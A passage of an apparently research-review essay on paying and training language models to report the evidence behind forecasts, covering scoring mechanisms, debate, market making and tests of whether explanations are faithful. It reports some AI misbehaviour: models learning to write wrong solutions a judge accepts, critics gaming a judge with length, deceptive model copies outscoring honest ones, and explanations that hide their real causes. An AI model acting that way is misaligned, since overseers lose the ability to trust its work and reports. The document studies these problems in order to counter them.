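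Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the truth serum rewards surprise rather than agreement, so a fully predicted mistake gets no reward. But a reward of zero also doesn't push the model away from the mistake, and they acknowledge that their training would preserve a false belief.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether their score merely measures similarity to an honest majority. Small experts still did well when the models came from different families and, separately, when equal numbers of models were honest and deceptive. But in another test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher until three of the four were deceptive, when the results were mixed. Shared mistakes could be harder to handle than these lies, because models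 with the same misconception give the same wrong answer, while models that lie separately may tell different lies.

Agreement between models is still useful evidence on some questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement with other models to choose among one model's 12 candidate solutions to each problem. This beat choosing the model's own most common answer on all seven sets of problems, and on one set it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. The paper attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors and finds that shared errors limit it. Agreement is most informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no forecast has only one, so models that are wrong always agree.

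A shared false belief does less harm in evidence reports than in answers. If the outdated page lowered both models' forecasts, the aggregator wants both to mention the tunnel, because she can then check the claim and correct both forecasts. Stock reasons are a bigger problem. Any model can write that large projects often run late, whether or not this affected its forecast, and other models will probably write it too. To avoid rewarding such reasons, the aggregator could add to the synopsis an explanation written by a model that has seen only the question.

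### Scores for evidence instead of answers

No study appears to have used peer prediction to score a language model's account of the evidence behind a probability. Lu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues scored reviews that contain reasons, but the reasons support judgments of papers and restaurants, not probabilities. Qiu and colleagues came close in one respect, because their expert predicted whole reasoning texts. These were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasons counted for much more of the score than the final answers.

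But they compared the scores with the participants' honesty, accuracy and size, and didn't check whether the stated reasons had produced the answers. A model that reached the right answer from memory and then wrote a conventional argument for it could score just as well. Researchers could test this by giving several models documents that overlap in known ways and rewarding their reports with a synopsis-based score. They could then check whether the rewarded models are more likely than unrewarded ones to name the documents that changed their forecasts.

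## Paying for explanations that improve a reader's forecast

Peer prediction pays for an explanation according to how well it predicts other explanations. If somebody will eventually learn the outcome, an asker can instead pay according to how much the explanation improves a reader's forecast. The reader gives a probability before and after reading. The asker later scores both against the outcome and pays the writer the difference, so a writer who repeats what the reader already knows earns nothing.

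### Paying for the change in a forecast

This payment comes from *market scoring rules*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 2003 for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Forecasters take turns revising one public probability. Each earns the score of her revised probability minus the score of the previous probability.

Suppose the public probability that the metro line will open on time starts at 20%. The first forecaster has read the operator's announcement, the inspector's report and the newspaper story, and moves it to 60%. The second has read the same announcement and the supplier's statement, and moves it to 69%. Under the logarithmic rule, they earn:

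| Revision | If the line opens on time | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| 60% to 69% | 0.14 | −0.26 |

A forecaster can't change the probability she starts from, so she does best by replacing it with her honest probability. The payments add up to the total improvement in score, which is 1.24 points if the line opens on time. The asker never owes more than 1.61 points, the difference in score between 20% and certainty. A third forecaster who has read only the operator's announcement can't improve on 69% and earns nothing. Peer prediction, by contrast, can pay forecasters more for reading the same article.

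But the second forecaster can reach 69% only if she knows that the first had also read the announcement. She can't learn this from the 60% alone, and a market scoring rule pays the first forecaster nothing for explaining it.

### Why forecasters keep their reasons to themselves

If a forecaster explains her reasons before revising the public probability, someone else can make the revision and collect the payment. If she explains afterwards, she gets no reward for her time and may give away an advantage on her next turn.

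Tournaments that rank forecasters against each other discourage sharing even more, because a reason that helps a rival can lower the writer's own rank. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, while the other nine commented on between 0.7% and 21%. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less over time after realising that "it's better for me not to share". The low rates might also reflect the effort of writing, and forecasters who do share benefit when others point out their mistakes.

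Forecasters can also gain by spreading false information. In July 2017, an unknown polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited, although one political scientist thought the more likely motive was to fool the press.

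Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding each forecaster for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast as well as her own. The organiser has to pay each forecaster directly according to this score, so she can't fix her budget in advance. If she uses the score to divide a fixed prize instead, helping a rival again reduces a forecaster's own payout. They also suggest having different people gather information and make forecasts, so that the forecasters can say which information changed their minds.

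### Experts and a supervisor

Srinivasan and colleagues turned a similar separation into a payment scheme, which they call a *deliberation mechanism*. It builds on their model of overlapping evidence, in which rationales let later readers count shared evidence once. It works as follows:

1. Experts arrive one at a time and read all the earlier reports. Each reports a probability and may add a rationale, which costs her some effort.
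2. A supervisor with no evidence of her own reads each report and gives the asker an updated probability.
3. Once the outcome is known, the asker pays the supervisor the logarithmic score of each probability she gave, minus the score of the prior.
4. The asker pays each expert the change in the supervisor's score that followed her report, times a multiplier.

These payments alone don't give experts a reason to write rationales. An honest expert who has read every earlier report knows at least as much as the supervisor, so the supervisor should adopt the expert's probability even without a rationale. Leaving the rationale out therefore saves the expert effort and doesn't change what the expert earns.

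But the supervisor earns more if every expert writes a rationale, because later experts can then combine the evidence correctly. She therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without one, so an expert who sends only a number doesn't change her forecast and earns nothing.

The supervisor's commitment to discard reports given without reasons has to be believable, and she will be tempted to break it. If an honest expert says 60% without giving reasons, staying at 20% lowers the supervisor's expected score at that step by 0.38 points. A computer program that discards such reports automatically would be easier to trust than a person who has promised to do so.

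Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, given this commitment and a large enough multiplier, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is honest and every expert writes a rationale. An expert who misstates her probability lowers her expected payment, but she loses nothing by giving a false rationale that supports the same probability. The basic mechanism therefore doesn't strictly reward a true account of the evidence.

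Their remedy is to also pay each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores. Suppose the first expert moved from 20% to 50% because of the operator's announcement, but claims that an engineer told her. The second expert has read the same announcement, mistakes it for new evidence and moves to 80%, when the right answer is still 50%. The false explanation lowers the supervisor's expected score by 0.22 points, and the first expert now bears part of that loss. This works only when a later expert has overlapping evidence, so the last expert to report can still invent her reasons.

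The multiplier has to cover the cost of writing a rationale. If that takes $10 worth of effort, an expert who expects to add 0.38 points, like the first metro forecaster, needs over $26 per point, while one who expects to add only 0.018 points, like the second, needs about $545. Later experts usually have less to add, so the multiplier has to rise as the process goes on.

When the multiplier rises, a forecaster who can report twice under different names can profit by misleading the supervisor and then correcting her. The first forecaster could hide the inspector's report, move the supervisor to 75%, and return later to reveal it and bring her down to 60%. The forecaster would expect to lose 0.054 points at $26 each on the first report, or about $1.40, and earn the same number of points at $545 each on the second, or about $29. The equilibrium result assumes that each expert reports once.

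### When nobody observes the outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues also sketch a version for questions whose outcome nobody will learn. The asker reads each report's rationale herself and then records her probability. The process then has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, her last probability stands in for the outcome, and experts earn money for having moved her towards that probability.

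Because the process has a 2% chance of ending after each report, an expert can expect about 50 more reports to follow hers, so many readers could earn money by correcting a misleading rationale. This protection fails if all the later experts share the same mistake, as with the outdated page about a second tunnel, because the final probability will reflect it too.

### What the reader has to understand

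The theory assumes that every reader understands each rationale perfectly, so the next reader would recognise the same announcement even if two experts described it in different words. A supervisor also has to notice when a rationale doesn't fit its probability. Because the supervisor adopts each expert's probability, the next expert does most of the difficult reading, which is separating old evidence from new.

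Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the supervisor, since it can read long rationales and doesn't need payment. But they haven't tested the mechanism, and a model might adopt every expert's number without reading the reasons.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives language models different documents and has them exchange arguments, along with the full text of every document they cite. The models don't share probabilities, because numbers tend to pull the other models towards them. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) instead shows each model the other two models' probabilities and rationales. It asks the model what evidence it had missed and tells it not to feel obliged to update. Withholding the probabilities makes a model rely on the evidence, but it also hides any information that another model could convey in a probability and not in words.

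### Showing only what would change a decision

Full rationales can take more time to read than a decision is worth. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, ask how to reward an expert for giving a decision maker only the information that matters. In their example, a manager chooses between her old software and a new version. She values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The expert gives these probabilities:

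| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The expert can shorten the forecast by merging outcomes, and the manager then treats the merged outcomes as equally likely. Her choice depends on which ones the expert merges:

| Outcomes kept separate | Value of old | Value of new | Choice |
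|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |
| None | 6.00 | 6.00 | Old, because she keeps it in a tie |

Hudson and colleagues define two forecasts the manager might want. The first is the simplest forecast that *settles* the decision, so that no further detail would change it, and here it takes three outcomes. The second is the simplest forecast that leads to the choice she would make with full information. Here it needs no breakdown, since the tie happens to give the right answer. A reader who wants to understand the decision will prefer the forecast that settles it.

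They proved that no payment rule can always make a single expert provide either kind. When no detail matters to a decision, the rule must give its highest score to a forecast that merges everything. But an expert can then send that forecast when detail does matter, and the manager won't find out because she sees only the result of the software she chose. For example, if the new software had a 75% chance of exceeding the target and no chance of merely meeting it, its value would be 7.75 and she should choose it, but the three-outcome forecast would be the same as before.

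Two experts with the same information can solve this problem. In the *second-opinion mechanism*, the first expert gives a simple forecast and the second may add detail. The first expert's score is twice the simplicity of her own forecast minus the simplicity of the second's, with a further 4 subtracted if the added detail changes the decision. The second expert's score is the negative of the first's.

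Suppose the report is a list of test results, and its simplicity starts at 1 and falls by 1/24 with each test. If the first expert sends two tests that settle the decision, the second expert adds nothing and the first earns 0.92. If the first sends only one test and the second adds one that reverses the decision, the first earns −3. The first expert therefore does best by sending the smallest list that leads to a decision nobody can reverse by adding tests, and in equilibrium the second expert repeats that list unchanged.

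The *rebuttal mechanism* gives the first expert another turn. She avoids the penalty if she can add detail that changes the decision back, so the second expert gains only from a reversal that would last. In equilibrium, the first expert provides the simplest forecast that leads to the full-information choice.

### Experiments with pixels and unit tests

Hudson and colleagues first tested the second-opinion payments on images of handwritten digits. A model chose which of an image's 784 pixels to show to a judge, a separate network that gave a probability for each digit. The same model played both experts, and the judge's decision counted as changed if its probabilities shifted by more than a set threshold. After training, the model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels for one digit, and the judge identified 98.6% of digits correctly. When the model had to make one choice of pixels for two images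 at once, it revealed an average of 54.3, and accuracy per digit was also 98.6%.

Most of these selections led the judge to the right answer, but its decision could change when it saw more of the image. Hudson and colleagues searched for up to 32 extra pixels that would change the judge's decision, and also compared that decision with the one on the whole image. Only 40.7% of the selections for single digits and 17.9% of those for pairs passed both checks. They then trained the model with more attempts to overturn each selection and a lower threshold for a changed decision. The share that passed rose to 90.6% for single digits, but the average number of pixels in this test rose from 31.4 to 71.5.

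The second experiment is closer to an evidence report. Claude Opus 5 read two flawed solutions to a programming problem and wrote tests to show which was better. Claude Sonnet 5 then chose between them using only the test results. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Stronger demands for brevity cut this to just under 2, but Sonnet made worse choices. Prompts that described the two mechanisms led to shorter lists and better choices than the ordinary prompts. One that explained the rebuttal payments led to an average of 2.5 tests and 86% correct choices. The second expert never took a turn, so the gain came from describing the incentives to the model.

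Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the second-opinion payments, with judges that could read the code as well as the test results. On problems held back from training, the results were:

| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
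| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Accuracy fell during training in seven of the eight models, though Hudson and colleagues describe it as nearly flat and only Nemotron 3 Nano's fall was statistically significant. The three models that cut the most tests each lost at least four points, so they probably dropped some tests that mattered.

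### Training a writer on its reader's forecasts

Developers can also use the accuracy of a reader's forecasts as the reward when they train a language model to write. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a given reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading the model's text.

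They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph gave both with matching confidence. They trained Llama to write such paragraphs. Second, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the correct answer after reading Llama's paragraph. Two small models acted as the reader. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

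Human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of a version trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Calibration also improved on science questions and short biographies, which the model had not trained on.

But a writer can earn the reward without giving any evidence. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, so a paragraph that says only "I estimate a 60% chance" can score as well as one that gives the reasons. An aggregator could change this by training with readers who have evidence of their own. Suppose the reader has seen the operator's announcement and the supplier's statement, and the writer is the first metro forecaster. If the writer itemises the evidence, the reader can reach the correct 69%. If she hears only "60%" and treats it as independent of her own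 evidence, she moves to 90%, and her expected score is 0.16 points lower than it would be at 69%. If she ignores it and stays at her own 60%, she loses only 0.02 points. So how strongly this training rewards evidence depends on how the reader uses a probability given without reasons.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies a related reward to a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer. A frozen copy of the model, the *listener*, reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability for each image. Half the main reward depends on the answer being correct, and the other half on how far the listener's probability for the correct image exceeds 50%. The combined reward raised accuracy, including on images unlike those in training.

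However, the listener's part of the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the writer thinks one image has a 70% chance of being the right answer. If the listener also ends at 70%, the expected excess over 50% is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the writer persuades the listener to be certain, the expected excess rises to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The writer is therefore rewarded for exaggerating, which Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward would discourage.

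### Debate and market making

In *debate*, two models argue before a judge, and each tries to win the verdict. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the analogy from complexity theory they used to support it. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to a modest amount of computation could correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for the judge alone.

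Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has helped most when the debaters can quote a passage the judge can't see. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the evidence debaters bring to the judge's attention.

In one set of experiments, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem was correct. The judge heard either from the stronger model alone or also from a critic, who could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved a combined measure of how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models. It made no clear difference for the other two.

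The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting both sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

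In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite model as a fixed judge. When the judge's approval of a solution was the only reward, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for longer with the critic, which matters because a developer without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

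Critics can mislead judges too. In early runs, the judge favoured long text, so the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but such limits can keep a critic from fully explaining a valid objection.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) has one model predict what a person will finally think about a question. A second model then writes something to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. Suppose the person has seen the operator's announcement and the newspaper story and thinks the metro line has a 75% chance of opening on time. If the second model can bring her down to 60% by showing her the inspector's report, the first model should predict 60% from the start. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, partly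 because it gives each model an incentive to consider only the current step.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that their mechanism resembles Hubinger's market making, since both reward changes in a reader's belief. The main difference is that they score the final belief against the outcome, while market making rewards any change the second model can produce. Under market making, if a false argument persuades the person and nobody can refute it, the first model should predict that it will succeed.

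### Selective and persuasive explanations

A writer who earns money by changing a reader's mind may do so with misleading text, which can include true statements that leave out other facts. Basing the writer's reward on how well the reader's forecast scores against the outcome removes some of this temptation. If the first metro forecaster believes 60% but hides the inspector's report, and the reader moves to 75%, both have an expected score 0.054 points lower than if the reader had moved to 60%.

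But the writer can still hide the inspector's report if she understates the newspaper story to compensate. The report had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and the story had a ratio of 3. If she leaves out the report and gives the story a ratio of only 1.5, the reader still reaches 60%, and the writer receives the same payment for that forecast. If the reader later finds the report, they will treat it as new evidence and drop to 43%, although the right answer is still 60%.

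Outcome scoring can reward exaggeration when the reader is too cautious. Imran and colleagues found that language models' log odds moved less than half as far as their own likelihood ratios implied. A reader whose log odds move exactly half as far would go from 20% to only 38% on evidence with a ratio of 6. The writer would score higher by claiming a ratio of 36, which would take this reader to 60%, the correct forecast. But any aggregator who used the stated ratio would be badly wrong.

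A second agent can expose an omission if it knows the missing evidence and has a reason to reveal it. Suppose a commuter will give up her bus pass if the metro line has at least a 70% chance of opening on time. Under the second-opinion mechanism, an expert who hides the inspector's report and leaves her forecast at 75% risks the penalty, because another expert can reveal the report and reverse her decision. But the supplier's statement would only raise her forecast from 60% to 69%, which wouldn't change her decision, so the mechanism rewards leaving it out.

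That suits the commuter but not an aggregator, who needs the supplier's statement to combine this forecast with others. She could treat her probability as the decision and count any shift of more than, say, three percentage points as a change in it. The digit experiment suggests this would work but make reports longer, since the model revealed more pixels when smaller changes counted. She would also need a second agent that has read the same material. Hudson and colleagues used the same model for both experts, but if only one model has read the inspector's report, no other agent can add what the report says.

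Evidence that the reader can check is the best protection against invented claims. Hudson and colleagues ran every test on both solutions, so a model couldn't misreport the results. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* passes on the documents themselves, so the next model can check whether a citation supports the claim. But neither method covers what a model learned in training. Even with every document attached, the reader can confirm that the inspector reported signal faults but not that the report changed the model's forecast.

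## Testing whether the stated evidence produced the number

A researcher can test whether the inspector's report changed the metro forecast by deleting the report from the prompt and running the model again. This experiment is easy to run and repeat because a language model starts afresh with each prompt, whereas a person can't forget a document on request. Researchers use this and related experiments to check whether explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they name what caused the model's answer.

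### Faithful or merely plausible

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. The first metro model's list of three documents is plausible. If the model had copied its 60% from a betting site, the list would still be just as plausible, but it would not be faithful.

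An explanation can be faithful even when the forecast is bad, as when a model bases its 60% on a horoscope and reports that it did. Faithfulness is also separate from calibration, which concerns only the numbers. A model that copies betting odds and lists invented reasons for them might still be perfectly calibrated.

Grades for written reasoning mostly measure plausibility. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark of forecasting questions from the prediction market Kalshi. A language model graded forecasters' reasoning from 1 to 5 on how well it chose sources, used evidence, combined that evidence, derived the probability from it, and recognised uncertainty. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68. The widest gap was in combining evidence, where they scored 4.14 and 2.29. Human graders who checked 170 of the forecasts differed from the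 grading model by less than half a point on average.

A grader can notice when a probability doesn't fit the reasons given for it, but can't tell whether reasons that do fit had any part in producing it. They could easily have played no part in Prophet Arena, where the prompts contained market prices as well as news. Models given only the prices forecast almost as accurately, on average, as models given both. A model could therefore follow the price, write a careful discussion of the news, and get a high grade.

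### How the tests work

A *removal test* deletes something the explanation cites. The metro model's list gives the operator's announcement a likelihood ratio of 4. If the list is right, deleting the announcement should lower the odds from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a forecast of 27%. If the forecast falls only to 50%, the announcement changed the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the list overstated its effect. The researcher has to run each version several times because a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

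An *insertion test* adds something misleading, such as a false article reporting that the city has run out of money for the line. If the forecast falls, a faithful explanation should mention the article.

In a *simulatability test*, an observer (a person or another model) predicts how the model being tested would answer an altered question, such as what it would forecast if the inspector had found no faults. If the model's explanation names the real causes of its original answer, observers who read the explanation should predict better than observers who don't.

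Between 2023 and 2025, several studies ran insertion tests that added hints to prompts, such as a sign of which answer the user favoured, and checked whether models that followed a hint reported doing so. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests no longer suit the best models, which increasingly resist the hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for it to report. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Inserting news articles instead of hints avoids the problem of resistance, because a good forecaster ought to respond to news.

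### Taking articles away from a forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues ran removal and insertion tests on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. The questions have short answers, such as the court where a rapper charged with a terror offence will first appear, and most prompts include several news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

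For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time from the prompt and ran each version three times. This gave 1,303 comparisons with the complete prompts. For each comparison, they measured how far the average stated probability moved and how much the reasoning text changed beyond the usual variation between runs.

If the reasoning reflected the evidence, the text should have changed most when the probability changed most. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%) the text changed no more than it does between runs of the same prompt.

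The 23% is rough because averages of three runs are noisy. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs, chance would move it by more than five points in about 35% of comparisons, the same share as 460 out of 1,303. Some of the 107 removals may therefore have had no effect. But the measure can also miss unfaithful reasoning, because random variation will make the text look changed about half the time even when a removal has no effect on it.

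The measurements can also miss important changes. Text similarity depends on shared words and characters, so a model could delete the one sentence that mattered and barely change the score. The stated probability applies only to the answer the model chose, so it would stay the same if the model switched from one court at 60% to another at 60%.

The insertion test gave a much better result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and also judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited it:

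| Effect of the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Influenced the forecast, and the reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| Influenced the forecast, but the reasoning didn't cite it | 2.5% |
| The reasoning cited it, but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |

The reasoning did not mention the article for 2.9% of the questions where the article influenced the forecast. That figure counts the influence as disclosed if any of the three runs cited the article. Counting each run separately gives 3.8%.

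Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing 2.9% directly with 23%, since the percentages have different denominators. Some difference is still to be expected, because a false article written to change the forecast is probably the most striking item in the prompt, while a real article may add only a little to what the others report. Models may disclose large influences and leave out small ones, which would be a problem for an aggregator who needs to add up several small influences.

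Because the model reports its evidence, she could recognise a false story and discount the forecast. She would need to do this often, since the model accepted the fabricated evidence on 84% of the questions.

### Confidence inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues also trained *probes*, small classifiers that estimate the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Training a probe requires questions with known outcomes but leaves the model itself unchanged. The probes were better calibrated than the probabilities the models stated. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

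| Model | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than the stated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either measure, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. The probe's advantage was mostly that its numbers were closer to how often the answers were right. An aggregator with a record of the model's forecasts could get much of the same benefit by correcting the stated probabilities, for instance by treating a stated 75% as 44%, which is how often such answers were right. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better than the stated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

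Sarfati and colleagues' term for the probes, "lie detectors", is too strong. Across the removal and insertion tests, shifts in the probe's estimate correlated with shifts in the stated probability at 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the text hadn't changed, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

This is evidence that the shift in the stated number reflects a shift inside the model. It isn't evidence of a lie, and the researcher already knew from the stated probability that the forecast had moved. A probe also gives only one number, so she would still have to remove articles and compare the results to learn which article was responsible.

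### Forecasts made before the reasoning

The same study tested how much of a forecast is settled before a model writes any reasoning. The researchers gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two other sets. Its confidence was nearly the same either way, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points.

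So on most questions the written steps did not produce the answer, but they could still correctly describe what did. The model processes the articles before it writes anything, so it may weigh them then and report them accurately afterwards, as a doctor might recognise a rash at a glance and then point out the signs.

The spread of the model's immediate answers may also indicate how much evidence it has. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before reasoning. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the third with the narrowest spread, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third with the widest. The prompts contained the right answer for 16% of questions in the narrowest third and only 5% in the widest. An aggregator could use a wide spread as a sign that the model needs more documents.

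### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest simulatability test, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. To keep the second case in each pair realistic, the researchers mostly took it from the same data set as the first, choosing one that differed from the first in at most two features.

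If the predictors are right a fraction A₀ of the time without explanations and A₁ with them, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. It is 1 if they make every prediction right, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they mislead. Some of the results were:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain |
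|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%, but an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (a series of related models, such as Gemini 3). The gains were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations.

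Part of the reason is that predictors without an explanation predicted too many changes. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 18%. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have this effect, so the best evidence of self-knowledge is the extra gain from a model's own explanation. That gain was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in all five families of models.

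Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The 5–15% could overstate the harm explanations did, since some of these predictors would also have been wrong without an explanation.

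The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. For all eight proprietary models, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families, high-confidence explanations helped predictors more than medium-confidence ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, high-confidence explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points and medium-confidence ones by 8.9. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 11.5 and 9.1. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

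Higher confidence did not mean more accurate answers. Across all 18 models, 57% of high-confidence answers were right, compared with 58% of medium-confidence and 68% of low-confidence answers. An aggregator might therefore use a proprietary model's confidence to decide how far to trust its explanation, but not its answer. Confidence may be linked to the explanation's reliability because, when a single feature dominates a case, the model reports high confidence and the explanation is easy to write.

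### The reader and the format matter

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions better after reading its explanations. The gain averaged about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. The gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. A simulatability score therefore depends on the reader and the questions as well as the explanation.

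Format made a large difference in another experiment by the same researchers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about a passage, then asked GPT-5 mini to predict their answers to another question about it. They compared six kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Rise in exact predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
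| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence, plus the most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

They found the influential sentences by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Quoting just the right sentence helped far more than a fluent explanation written afterwards, which is a good reason to ask models to quote their evidence.

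The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over explanations is less certain. In one published example, the model had already noted in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention the office the follow-up question is about. Mayne and colleagues also found that for Qwen models, explanations averaging 135 words helped predictors more than raw reasoning averaging 722 words.

### Whether hedging matches internal confidence

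An explanation also conveys confidence through its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares how certain each step of a model's reasoning sounds with how certain the model is internally. A language model rated how certain the wording sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden states, from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, and from how often it wrote something consistent when it redid the step ten times.

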